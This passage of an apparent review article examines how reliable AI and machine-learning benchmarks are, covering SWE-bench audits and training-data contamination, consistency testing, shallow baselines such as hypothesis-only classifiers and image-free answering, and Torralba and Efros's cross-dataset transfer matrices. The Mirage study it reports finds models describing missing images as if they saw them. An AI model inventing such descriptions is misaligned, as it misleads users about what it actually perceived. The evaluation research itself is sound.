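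- In 18.8 percent, the tests are too wide and check for things that the description leaves out. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1 percent have various other flaws.

About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass any of them, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 six months earlier. That score would have been less than three points below the ceiling, although there appeared to be 19 points of room for improvement on the leaderboard.

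However, this ceiling was not fixed, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes the detail that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. That detail seems to have come from the model's training data.

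To look for such contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, with up to 15 turns for each. All three reproduced the original fix or specific wording for some of the problems. This shows that they had seen the material, but not how much it raised each model's score.

A flawed problem of this type could look highly discriminating in an item analysis. This would happen if only models that know the hidden requirement pass, and the stronger models happen to know more of the material. An evaluator who chose items by discrimination alone would keep the problem, and the benchmark would increasingly measure what models had memorized.

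The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate for the whole benchmark at 5 to 10 percent, but OpenAI's count implies at least 16 percent. The true rate may be higher, because an audit of failures mostly finds tests that reject correct fixes. Tests that accept wrong fixes, which would make scores too high, are more likely to be among the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, and this audit left those out.

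In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. By July it had audited that one too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A newer, harder benchmark therefore does not necessarily have fewer broken tasks. Hard tasks often have long lists of requirements, so test writers have more chances to leave one out of the description.

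Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is probably the most useful of these for comparing models, because it shows directly whether a ranking stays the same without the doubtful items. It will have a larger standard error if the subset is much smaller, but the removed items were also adding noise.

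### Does saturation mean that models have mastered the task?

When the best models all score near 100 percent on a benchmark with an accurate answer key, they have mastered the task well enough for many purposes, but the scores are weaker evidence when rare failures matter. A model that answers all of 1,000 items correctly could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That is one failure in about 330 uses, which would be too many for a program that pays invoices. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 items without a failure and a key almost free of errors.

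*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, tested how consistently models answer simple questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three variants with changed names, order or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

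The main measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. It is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model gets one question right in five of six runs, an accuracy of 83 percent. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and only five of them leave out the failed run, so the model's chance of four correct answers on that question is one third.

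GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, has an ordinary accuracy of 97.8 percent and a family consistency of 92.4 percent. The table compares it with three other models. The standard errors come from the study's published confidence intervals, which are treated as independent.

| GPT-6.2 Astra compared with | Lead in accuracy | In standard errors | Lead in family consistency | In standard errors |
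|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 5.5 points | 1.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.2 points | 1.9 | 11.9 points | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.6 points | 4.3 | 29.4 points | 6.6 |

The same questions can thus be too easy under one scoring rule and still separate models under another. Ordinary accuracy leaves GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon just within 1.96 standard errors of each other, while family consistency separates them. The wider gaps in points overstate how much better family consistency separates models, because the standard errors grow too. Family consistency measures something slightly different from accuracy, since a model whose failures all fall on a few questions loses fewer families than one with equally many failures scattered across the benchmark. It also counts refusals as failures, which accounts for 4.4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's deficit.

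Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying ability rarely explains leading models' failures, since the top models almost always solve at least one question in a family on at least one attempt. But a model could meet that standard by solving one of a family's four questions and failing the other three every time. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures seem to recur. It has a 97.9 percent chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries, barely above its accuracy on a single try. It therefore seems to fail about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time, which looks more like a gap in ability than a lapse. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency comes from questions that a model failed in all six runs.

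Some of these stable failures could be errors in the answer key. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failed answers and judged only 3 percent of the wrong ones to be possibly correct. That would be about 167 answers, or nine per model if spread evenly, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers in total. But they may not be spread evenly, because when the key is wrong, models that give the right answer are marked wrong. Errors in the key could therefore explain a larger share of the best model's failures than of the other models' failures.

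Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The models did much better on text. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's family consistency is 98.3 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 90.2 percent on visual ones. Its overall consistency drops from 92.4 to 74.3 percent at a low reasoning setting, so a claim of mastery has to specify the reasoning setting.

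Failure rates on everyday questions are probably lower than these, because the researchers selected questions that models had already failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way with seven models. Most of the models in the study came out after the questions were written, so the selection didn't target them directly, but newer models often share the weaknesses of older ones.

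People don't get these questions right every time either. Four people attempted each original question without calculators or other tools, and they were right 80.3 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues then removed the questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that failed a quality check, which raised human accuracy to 90.8 percent. Nobody measured how consistently people answer. If each answer independently had a 90.8 percent chance of being right, a person would get all 16 answers right in only about 21 percent of families. Real people probably do better, since some find all four variants easy, but perfect consistency is clearly a stricter standard than human performance.

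A better argument against mastery is that models and people fail on different kinds of questions. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while models showed the reverse order. In terms of item response theory, people and models don't share one scale of difficulty. A model's high score on problems that most people find hard is therefore poor evidence that it can solve the ones they find easy.

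Kelly and colleagues also used item response theory to choose 28 families to publish. At each level of difficulty, they picked the original questions that best separated models. The published subset ranks models almost exactly as the full benchmark does, with a correlation of 0.97. It is less suited to comparing the leading models, because with only 28 families a consistency score near 92 percent would have a standard error of about five points. The questions that best separate models are also now the most likely to end up in training data, because they are public.

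SimpleBench also tests models on questions that people without special knowledge can answer. Its more than 200 multiple-choice questions cover everyday physical and social situations and include trick questions. The human baseline is 83.7 percent, the average of nine participants. The website has crossed out its earlier claim that this baseline was higher than every tested model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9 percent.

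The old claim was already weak because a score of 81.9 percent on about 200 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a lead of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. The human baseline is also uncertain. If people's scores typically differ from their average by ten points, the average of nine people has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a model that scores slightly above 83.7 percent has not clearly overtaken people either. Such a model gets about one question in six wrong, so unless many of the answer keys are faulty, it has neither mastered the test nor saturated it.

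## Evidence from shallow baselines: benchmarks solved without doing the task

Suppose the longest answer on a multiple-choice fractions exam is always the right one. A pupil who notices this can get full marks without understanding fractions, so full marks don't show that a pupil can add them.

Evaluators test whether a benchmark can be solved without doing the task by using a *shallow baseline*, a model that should not be able to do the task because it is very simple or is denied part of the input. They usually remove the same part of the input from every training and test item, train a new model on what remains, and score it. If it scores nearly as high as the best models, their high scores are not evidence that they did the task, although they may have done it.

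A baseline's score means little without a comparison to guessing. With three equally common answers, guessing scores 33 percent. A baseline that scores 67 percent can probably use a cue on about half of the items, since guessing on the other half would add the remaining 17 points.

### Hypothesis-only classifiers and one-line solutions

Each item in SNLI has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known shallow baseline, a simple classifier trained only on the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It scored 67.0 percent on SNLI, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On the two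 test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the items. They read a photo caption and made up one hypothesis of each kind. To contradict the caption, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "no". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose, such as providing for one's family. To write something that had to be true, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog".

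Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best full model they tested, scored 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. Its lead over a weaker model, DAM, was 1.0 point on the easy items and 3.3 points on the hard ones. The easy items make up two thirds of the test but account for only about two fifths of DIIN's overall lead. Dropping them still would not separate the models more clearly, because with SNLI's roughly 10,000 test items, the lead is about 3.6 standard errors on the whole test and 3.0 on the hard items alone. The shortcut therefore harmed SNLI's validity more than its ability to rank these two models.

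Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, used an even simpler baseline. Anomaly detectors search a series of measurements, such as the traffic on a server, for unusual stretches. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of basic code solves it, for instance by flagging every point that differs from the previous one by more than some threshold. Such lines solved 316 of the 367 series (86.1 percent) in Yahoo's widely used benchmark. Wu and Keogh consider this result competitive with most published detectors.

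That comparison favors the one-liners, because Wu and Keogh used the correct answers to search for the best settings for each series. Their result proves that a simple threshold exists in most of the series, but not that one program would find it in new data. They point out that deep learning detectors often have ten or more parameters too, but a fair test would set the parameters of both kinds of detector on separate data.

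Many of the Yahoo anomalies also lie near the end of the series, probably because recordings often stop when a machine breaks down, so a rule that always flags the last point does well. Tests that ask which step caused an AI agent to fail have a similar problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the run can verify a decisive step for only 11.1 percent of failures on τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools. For the rest, the label follows a convention and usually marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule can often find the labelled step from its position alone. On the failures with a verified step, such rules do little better than chance.

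### The audit of machine-text benchmarks

Programs that detect machine-written text have long scored suspiciously well. Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) noted in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* that some reached 99.9 percent in competitions but did noticeably worse in real use. Language models were improving during this period, which should have made detection harder.

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) checks ten sets of scientific texts from six published resources for formatting cues, which item response theory can't distinguish from style. The sets contain abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, some written by people and some by a language model given a title or prompt. The shallow baseline is a logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, on 27 features that ignore which words a text contains. The features include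 the length of the text and its sentences, the average word length, and the frequency of commas, digits and line breaks.

This classifier reached a macro-F1 between 0.833 and 0.997. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts. On balanced data, random guessing scores about 0.5 and giving every text the same label scores 0.333. Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalized the formatting by replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. The table gives the results for seven of the ten sets. Its last column gives the AUC of a classifier that uses only four formatting features. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

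| Texts | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, normalized | AUC, formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| IDMGSP, introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
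| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The large drops all occur on abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters, while the language models returned each abstract as one unbroken block. In the SemEval-2024 set, every human abstract contains a double space, compared with 2.0 percent of the machine abstracts. Labeling a text as human whenever it contains a double space is therefore about 99 percent accurate. The COLING-2025 set no longer has this difference in double spaces, but 90.6 percent of its human abstracts contain line breaks, compared with 26.3 percent of the machine ones.

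Voznyuk and Grabovoy say that their classifier beats every detector they evaluated on these three sets. This is true of the first three detectors they compared, the best of which scored 0.868. But in a later experiment they trained the language model RoBERTa on the same sets, and it scored 0.995 to 0.997. DeBERTa, a newer model, scored only 0.687 to 0.773, probably because its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units before the model processes it, discards line breaks and extra spaces, so DeBERTa could not use the cue. The gap of 22 to 31 points between the two models is therefore probably unrelated to how well they recognize machine prose.

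A successful shallow baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that other models use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also points out. To test whether detectors used the formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written texts the line breaks and punctuation style of human ones without changing any words. As a control, they reformatted the same texts in the machine style. For one public detector, built to recognize ChatGPT's answers, the human formatting reversed 42 to 58 percent of its correct decisions on the arXiv sets, after subtracting the control. (The 20 to 27 percent in the paper's abstract corresponds to the average drop in the detector's score.) That detector had originally recognized only 32 to 44 percent of the machine texts, so the reversals affect about 14 to 21 percent of all machine texts. The average score of another detector, RADAR, barely changed.

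Removing the cue from the training data also improved results on other datasets. RoBERTa models trained on the original arXiv sets scored 0.333 on four benchmarks from other sources, which means they gave every text the same label. After training on normalized text, they averaged 0.652, which is still closer to chance than to reliable detection. The effect was smaller across all ten sets. RoBERTa's average score on other sets rose from 0.662 to 0.692, while its score on its native test sets fell from 0.981 to 0.907. The gap between the two shrank by a third, mostly because the native scores fell.

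Voznyuk and Grabovoy found no relation between how easily a training set can be gamed and how much detectors trained on it lose on other benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.16, but ten sets are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The averages may also hide an effect, because the other benchmarks include related arXiv sets with the same line breaks.

### Two meanings of "easy"

On GPABench2 and CHEAT, formatting is almost no help in telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and normalizing it has almost no effect. A classifier based on the words themselves still scores at least 0.99. The main difference Voznyuk and Grabovoy found in these datasets is average word length, which they regard as a real difference between human and machine prose.

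A dataset can therefore be easy in two ways. The arXiv sets are easy because an accident of collection gives away the answer, so a high score on them reveals little about whether a detector can recognize machine prose. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, the task itself seems to be easy because ChatGPT's abstracts are easy to recognize. A high score on GPABench2 does suggest that a detector can recognize machine prose, at least for texts like these. Normalizing the formatting makes the arXiv sets harder and more valid, but it won't make ChatGPT's old abstracts hard to recognize, so a harder test would need texts from models that write more like people.

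Wu and Keogh treat a very easy problem as a possible sign of flawed data. If one line of code could perfectly sort photographs of two mosquito species, they would suspect that one species was stored as JPEG files and the other as GIFs. But they deliberately kept a few problems with one-line solutions in the archive they built to replace the flawed benchmarks, because some real anomalies are that obvious, such as the −9999 that one industrial program records for missing data. *PaAno* (2026) uses a different replacement, TSB-AD, which has corrected labels and more realistic anomalies.

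The distinction between the two meanings isn't always clear. ChatGPT wrote all of GPABench2's machine texts, using four prompt templates. Their word lengths may be typical of machine prose, or only of this model with these prompts, in which case the cue is also partly an accident of collection. One practical test is whether the cue would still be there in the texts a detector is used on. Line breaks often disappear when someone pastes a text into a form. Pasting doesn't change word length, but using a different model might.

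### Answering without the image or the question

For models that process both images and text, the natural shallow baseline is to withhold the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models this way on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average, and they often described the missing images as if they could see them.

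Part of that accuracy comes from guessing. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five choices per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 percent with the images and 43.8 percent without them, keeping 71 percent of its score. After subtracting from both scores the 20 points expected from guessing, the share is 57 percent. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.8 to 32.1 percent, keeping only a quarter of its accuracy above chance. Models can evidently differ a lot in how much they depend on the images, even on the same benchmark.

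Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Training on questions from the same source gave it an advantage, so the comparison is weak evidence about who reads X-rays best. But the model never received an X-ray, so many of the answers must be predictable from the questions and answer choices alone.

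They then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. This filter also removes many sound questions, because with five choices, at least one of three independent guessers would be right on 49 percent of questions. It also selects for questions that the models find hard. On what remained of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with the images, which is less than guessing would give.

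Still, cleaning a benchmark can show where a lead came from. On MMMU-Pro, a test with questions from 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76 percent to 68. On the 428 questions left after cleaning, it trailed by 67.1 percent to 68.2. The change in order could easily be due to chance, but the loss of an eight-point lead probably isn't. The lead came mostly from questions that at least one of the three models had answered without the image.

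A blind score doesn't show why a model can answer the questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by scoring a text-only model before and after training it on other items from the same test. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, training raised the score by 17.9 points. The way the designers generated the questions accidentally gave the answers patterns that a model can learn. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training lowered the score by 0.7 points, although GPT-4o answers 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that models mostly answer these from knowledge they already have. Many MMMU questions may therefore not need their images.

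Other researchers give the model only the answer choices, without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model this way. It scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where guessing gives 10 percent, and 83 percent on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50 percent.

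Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, object that answering correctly from the choices alone is not always a flaw. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent this way on ARC, a grade-school science test. The researchers read the written reasoning of three other models on ARC and found that the models sometimes tried to infer the missing question. When a model did this and then picked the right answer, its inferred question matched the original 83 percent of the time. A model that infers the question and answers it is using knowledge that the test is meant to measure. The objection is fair, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

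Even when models use real knowledge to answer from the choices alone, including the choices can make a benchmark worse at separating models. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on four medical benchmarks, with and without the answer choices. The smaller models trailed the larger ones by 10.1 points with the choices and by 13.4 points without them, so the multiple-choice format made the gap look smaller than it was.

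### When a shallow baseline fails

If a shallow baseline scores no better than guessing, it is tempting to conclude that the dataset is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset that refutes this. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that only the pair reveals the label:

| Code word in premise | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis F |
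|---|---|---|---|
| A | follows | neither | contradicts |
| C | contradicts | follows | neither |
| E | neither | contradicts | follows |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis cannot use the code to predict the label. A model given both can score 100 percent without understanding either sentence.

They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1 percent, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6, a gain equal to 15 percent of the items the first model had missed. In one of these items, the added noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying. The model correctly labels the pair a contradiction, apparently because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call such cues artifacts because the extra word seems useless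 to people. Nobody could properly judge the relation between two sentences from the hypothesis and one noun of the premise, although one could argue that the noun is legitimate information.

Different baselines also pick up different cues. *FarsTail* (Amirkhani, AzariJafari and colleagues, 2020) presents a Persian dataset of the same kind as SNLI, with sentences taken from exam questions and the web to try to limit such cues. A model given only the hypothesis still scored 55.3 percent, and one given only a measure of how many words the two sentences share scored 56.5 percent. Nearly half of the items were easy for one of these baselines and hard for the other.

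Removing the items that one baseline solves may not make a benchmark harder for another. Models prompted with only the answer choices do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. But a model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the choices alone scored 93 percent on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on HellaSwag.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model scores without the image or video. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they gave it only the question. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that models that at first refuse to answer without a video will often answer after a small change to the prompt. A low blind score can therefore result from refusals to answer rather than from a sound benchmark. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports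 that six open models scored between 1 and 10 percent without the images on its new visual benchmark. These low scores are encouraging, but a model trained on the questions might still find patterns that the six did not use.

A failed baseline rules out only one kind of cue, for one kind of model and prompt. When a baseline succeeds, the margin by which it beats chance is a minimum for how much of the benchmark models can solve from partial or superficial information. Its score is also a reference point for other models' scores. *Watch Before You Answer* reports that the text-only model GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.0 percent on VideoMME, a test of video understanding, without any video, while Video-LLaVA scored 39.9 percent with the videos. Video-LLaVA's score is therefore weak evidence that it understands videos. Such checks can be quick. Brown and colleagues needed about 36 minutes on one graphics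 processor to test all 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing a baseline score with every dataset.

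## Cross-dataset experiments: models that score higher on another dataset than on their own

Shallow baselines examine one dataset at a time, but evaluators can also compare datasets by training a model on each of several datasets for the same task and testing every model on every test set. The scores form a *transfer matrix* with a row for each training set and a column for each test set, so the diagonal holds the native scores, which models get on their own dataset's test. With the native scores left out, a row's average shows how well a model trained on that dataset does on the others, and a column's average shows the dataset's *easiness*, meaning how well models trained on other datasets do on its test set.

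A matrix allows two comparisons. Suppose Anna scores 70 on her own school's fractions exam and 90 on the other school's, where a local pupil, Ben, scores 95. Along Anna's row, she scores 20 points higher on the other exam, so that exam is probably easier. Down the column, she scores slightly lower than Ben, who studied the book for that exam. A transfer score "above native" refers to the comparison along the row, which is evidence about the two tests. The comparison down the column is evidence about the two training sets.

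### The founding experiment

Torralba and Efros published the best-known transfer matrix in 2011. They used six image datasets (SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC) and two objects that appear in all of them, "car" and "person". They tested models on finding the images that contain the object (classification) and on locating the object within an image (detection).

Every dataset contributed the same number of examples. For classification, each model trained on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without it, and each test had 50 with it and 1,000 without. For detection, the numbers were 100 and 1,000 in training, and 10 and 20,000 in testing. Torralba and Efros ran each test 20 times and averaged the results. Images without the object were far more common, but each task used the same ratio in every column, so class balance can't explain why some columns have higher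 scores.

The scores are *average precision*. The model ranks all test images from most to least likely to contain the object. For each image that contains the object, precision is the percentage of images ranked at or above it that also contain the object. The score is the average of these percentages. A perfect ranking scores 100, while a random one scores about 5 in the classification task because 50 of the 1,050 images contain the object.

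The matrix for "person" classification has native scores in bold:

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **16.1** | 11.8 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| LabelMe | 11.0 | **26.6** | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| PASCAL | 11.9 | 11.1 | **20.7** | 13.6 | 48.3 | 50.5 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.8 | **20.7** | 76.7 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
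| Caltech-101 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 22.5 | **99.6** | 65.8 | 25.0 |
| MSRC | 9.4 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 93.4 | **78.4** | 29.8 |
| Average of outside models | 9.8 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 46.7 | 45.0 | |

The model trained on the matching dataset has the best score in 20 of the 24 columns across the four matrices (two objects, two tasks). In the other four columns, a model trained on another dataset leads by at most 1.8 points. Matching training data helps partly because each dataset has a recognizable style. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, and it was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. Even with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

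Along the rows, however, some models score far higher on other datasets than on their own. The person classifier trained on ImageNet did so not only on Caltech-101 but also on MSRC, where it scored 61.0, about three times its native score. Torralba and Efros summarize each row by its percentage drop:

drop = (native score − average on the other test sets) / native score

For ImageNet this drop is minus 63 percent, which would mean that the classifier did much better on unfamiliar data. For PASCAL it is minus 31 percent. Both results come entirely from Caltech-101 and MSRC, as a recalculation without those two test sets shows:

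| Trained on | Native score | Average on all five others | Drop | Average without Caltech-101 and MSRC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.7 | 33.9 | −63% | 10.6 | 49% |
| PASCAL | 20.7 | 27.1 | −31% | 12.2 | 41% |

On the three harder test sets, the ImageNet classifier lost half its score and nearly two thirds of its margin over a random ranking. This failure to generalize did not show up on the two easy test sets.

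Which training set looks best depends on the test sets used. ImageNet has the highest row average in the matrix, 33.9. But SUN09 and LabelMe are foreign to four of the training sets, so they allow a fairer comparison among those four. On those two test sets, the ImageNet classifier averages 10.0, slightly below PASCAL at 11.5 and MSRC at 12.5.

Removing the easy test sets does not always reveal a failure to generalize. In person *detection*, the model trained on PASCAL scored on average 6 percent higher on the five other test sets than on its own, and 1 percent lower when Caltech-101 and MSRC were excluded. It scored 56.3 on its own test set and between 55.6 and 56.0 on the three harder ones, so it generalized to them.

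Across the four matrices, 18 of the 120 transfer scores are higher than the model's score on its own dataset, and 16 of those are on Caltech-101 or MSRC. The other two are from car classifiers. The one trained on PASCAL scored 43.9 on ImageNet and 35.2 on PASCAL, and the one trained on SUN09 scored 29.5 on LabelMe and 28.2 on SUN09.

### Easy to test on, poor to train on

A dataset can be poor for training even when its images show the object clearly. Caltech-101 is an example. Models trained and tested on it scored between 96.9 and 100 on the four tasks, which left almost no room for better models to score higher. But the car detector trained on Caltech-101 scored only 11.0 on PASCAL, where the detector trained on PASCAL scored 62.1. The Caltech-101 detector averaged 22.2 on the other five datasets, the lowest of the six detectors, and the next lowest averaged 33.4.

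Torralba and Efros also estimated how much a training example from one dataset is worth on another dataset's test, by comparing how many examples from each dataset a car detector needs to reach the same score. On PASCAL's test, one LabelMe example is worth 0.26 PASCAL examples, so replacing 1,000 PASCAL examples would take nearly 4,000 from LabelMe. A Caltech-101 example is worth nothing on that test. They concluded that Caltech-101 should have been retired long before.

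The case against Caltech-101 as a training set is weaker for classification. Its classifiers rank fourth of six by row average for both cars and people, even though their row averages are the only ones that aren't raised by Caltech-101's easy test images. On ImageNet's people test, the classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 22.5, while the one trained on ImageNet scored 20.7. The published drops for Caltech-101's classifiers, 73 and 75 percent, are large mainly because their native scores are close to 100. The percentage drop can therefore make ordinary transfer look terrible when the native test is easy, and poor transfer look excellent when the other datasets' tests are easy.

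MSRC was about as easy for outside models as Caltech-101, but it was not saturated. In the detection task, outside models averaged 61.7 on its cars and 63.7 on its people, the highest column averages in both matrices. The detector trained on PASCAL scored 74.8 on each, slightly more than MSRC's own detectors, which scored 74.3 on cars and 74.7 on people. But all of these scores are well below 100, and in "person" classification the six models' scores on MSRC ranged from 23.5 to 78.4. A test set with a high column average is easier than the others in the matrix, but it can still be hard enough to distinguish between models.

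The same caution applies to Caltech-101 when models trained on other datasets are tested on it. Their "person" classification scores range from 6.8, barely better than a random ranking, to 93.4. Caltech-101 was saturated for models trained on it, but it clearly separated the others. The wide range also suggests that its images resemble some training sets much more than others, so the average score of 46.7 doesn't reflect only how hard the images are.

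Torralba and Efros tested whether the *negatives*, the examples without the object, made some test sets easy. They kept each detector and the positives from its own dataset, but drew the same number of negatives as before from all six datasets combined.

| Dataset | Cars, own negatives | Cars, mixed negatives | People, own negatives | People, mixed negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
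| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

Scores on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL fell by 15 to 22 percent, so each dataset had left out some of the things that a detector confuses with a car or a person. ImageNet's scores rose, so its own negatives had been harder than the mixture. Torralba and Efros explain the stable scores on Caltech-101 and MSRC by saying that both datasets are too easy. This is convincing for Caltech-101, because its cars and people stood out even against the other datasets' backgrounds, so the ease lies in the pictures of the objects themselves. The explanation fits MSRC less well, because its scores did fall by 6 to 7 percent and its detectors still made many mistakes.

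### A formula for easiness

Column averages are hard to compare when some tasks are harder for everyone. Guillot and Thorey (2021), in *RobustSleepNet*, addressed this in a study of programs that divide a night's sleep into stages. They had eight datasets of recordings, which came from different clinics and groups of patients. Their formula for the easiness of dataset k is

easiness(k) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ F(i, k) / F(k, k), summed over every i other than k

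where N is the number of datasets and F(i, k) is the F1 score of a model trained on dataset i and tested on dataset k. Each outside model's score is divided by the native model's, and the easiness is the average of these ratios. The matching formula for a row, which they call *generalization*, averages the same ratios over all the test sets that a dataset's model did not train on.

DOD-H, a set of 25 nights from healthy sleepers, has the highest easiness in the matrix, at 96.5 percent. MrOS, whose participants are 81 years old on average, has the lowest, at 78.4 percent. MESA, a large dataset of older people, has the best generalization (95.5 percent) and one of the lowest easiness values (81.7 percent), which is the reverse of the pattern for detectors on Caltech-101.

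Three models trained on other datasets scored higher on DOD-H than the model trained on DOD-H itself, with 103.4, 101.2 and 100.3 percent of its score. These comparisons use the same test dataset, so they are evidence about the training data. The DOD-H model had only about 20 nights to train on in each run because the rest were used for testing, and Guillot and Thorey note that this puts the smallest datasets at a disadvantage.

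One row of the same matrix also includes a model that scored higher on another dataset than on its own. The model was trained on DOD-O, a set of 55 patients with sleep apnea, where its native F1 score was 80.5. On the healthy sleepers of DOD-H, it reached 103.4 percent of that dataset's native score of 81.6, or about 84.4, which is about four points higher than its score on DOD-O. This is plausible, because human experts also agree less often about the sleep stages of people with sleep disorders.

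Dividing by the native score changes what easiness means. Applied to the matrix for "person" classification, the formula puts Caltech-101 second from the bottom:

| Test set | Average of outside models | Native score | Easiness by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 13.2 | 20.7 | 64% |
| ImageNet | 13.1 | 20.7 | 63% |
| SUN09 | 9.8 | 16.1 | 61% |
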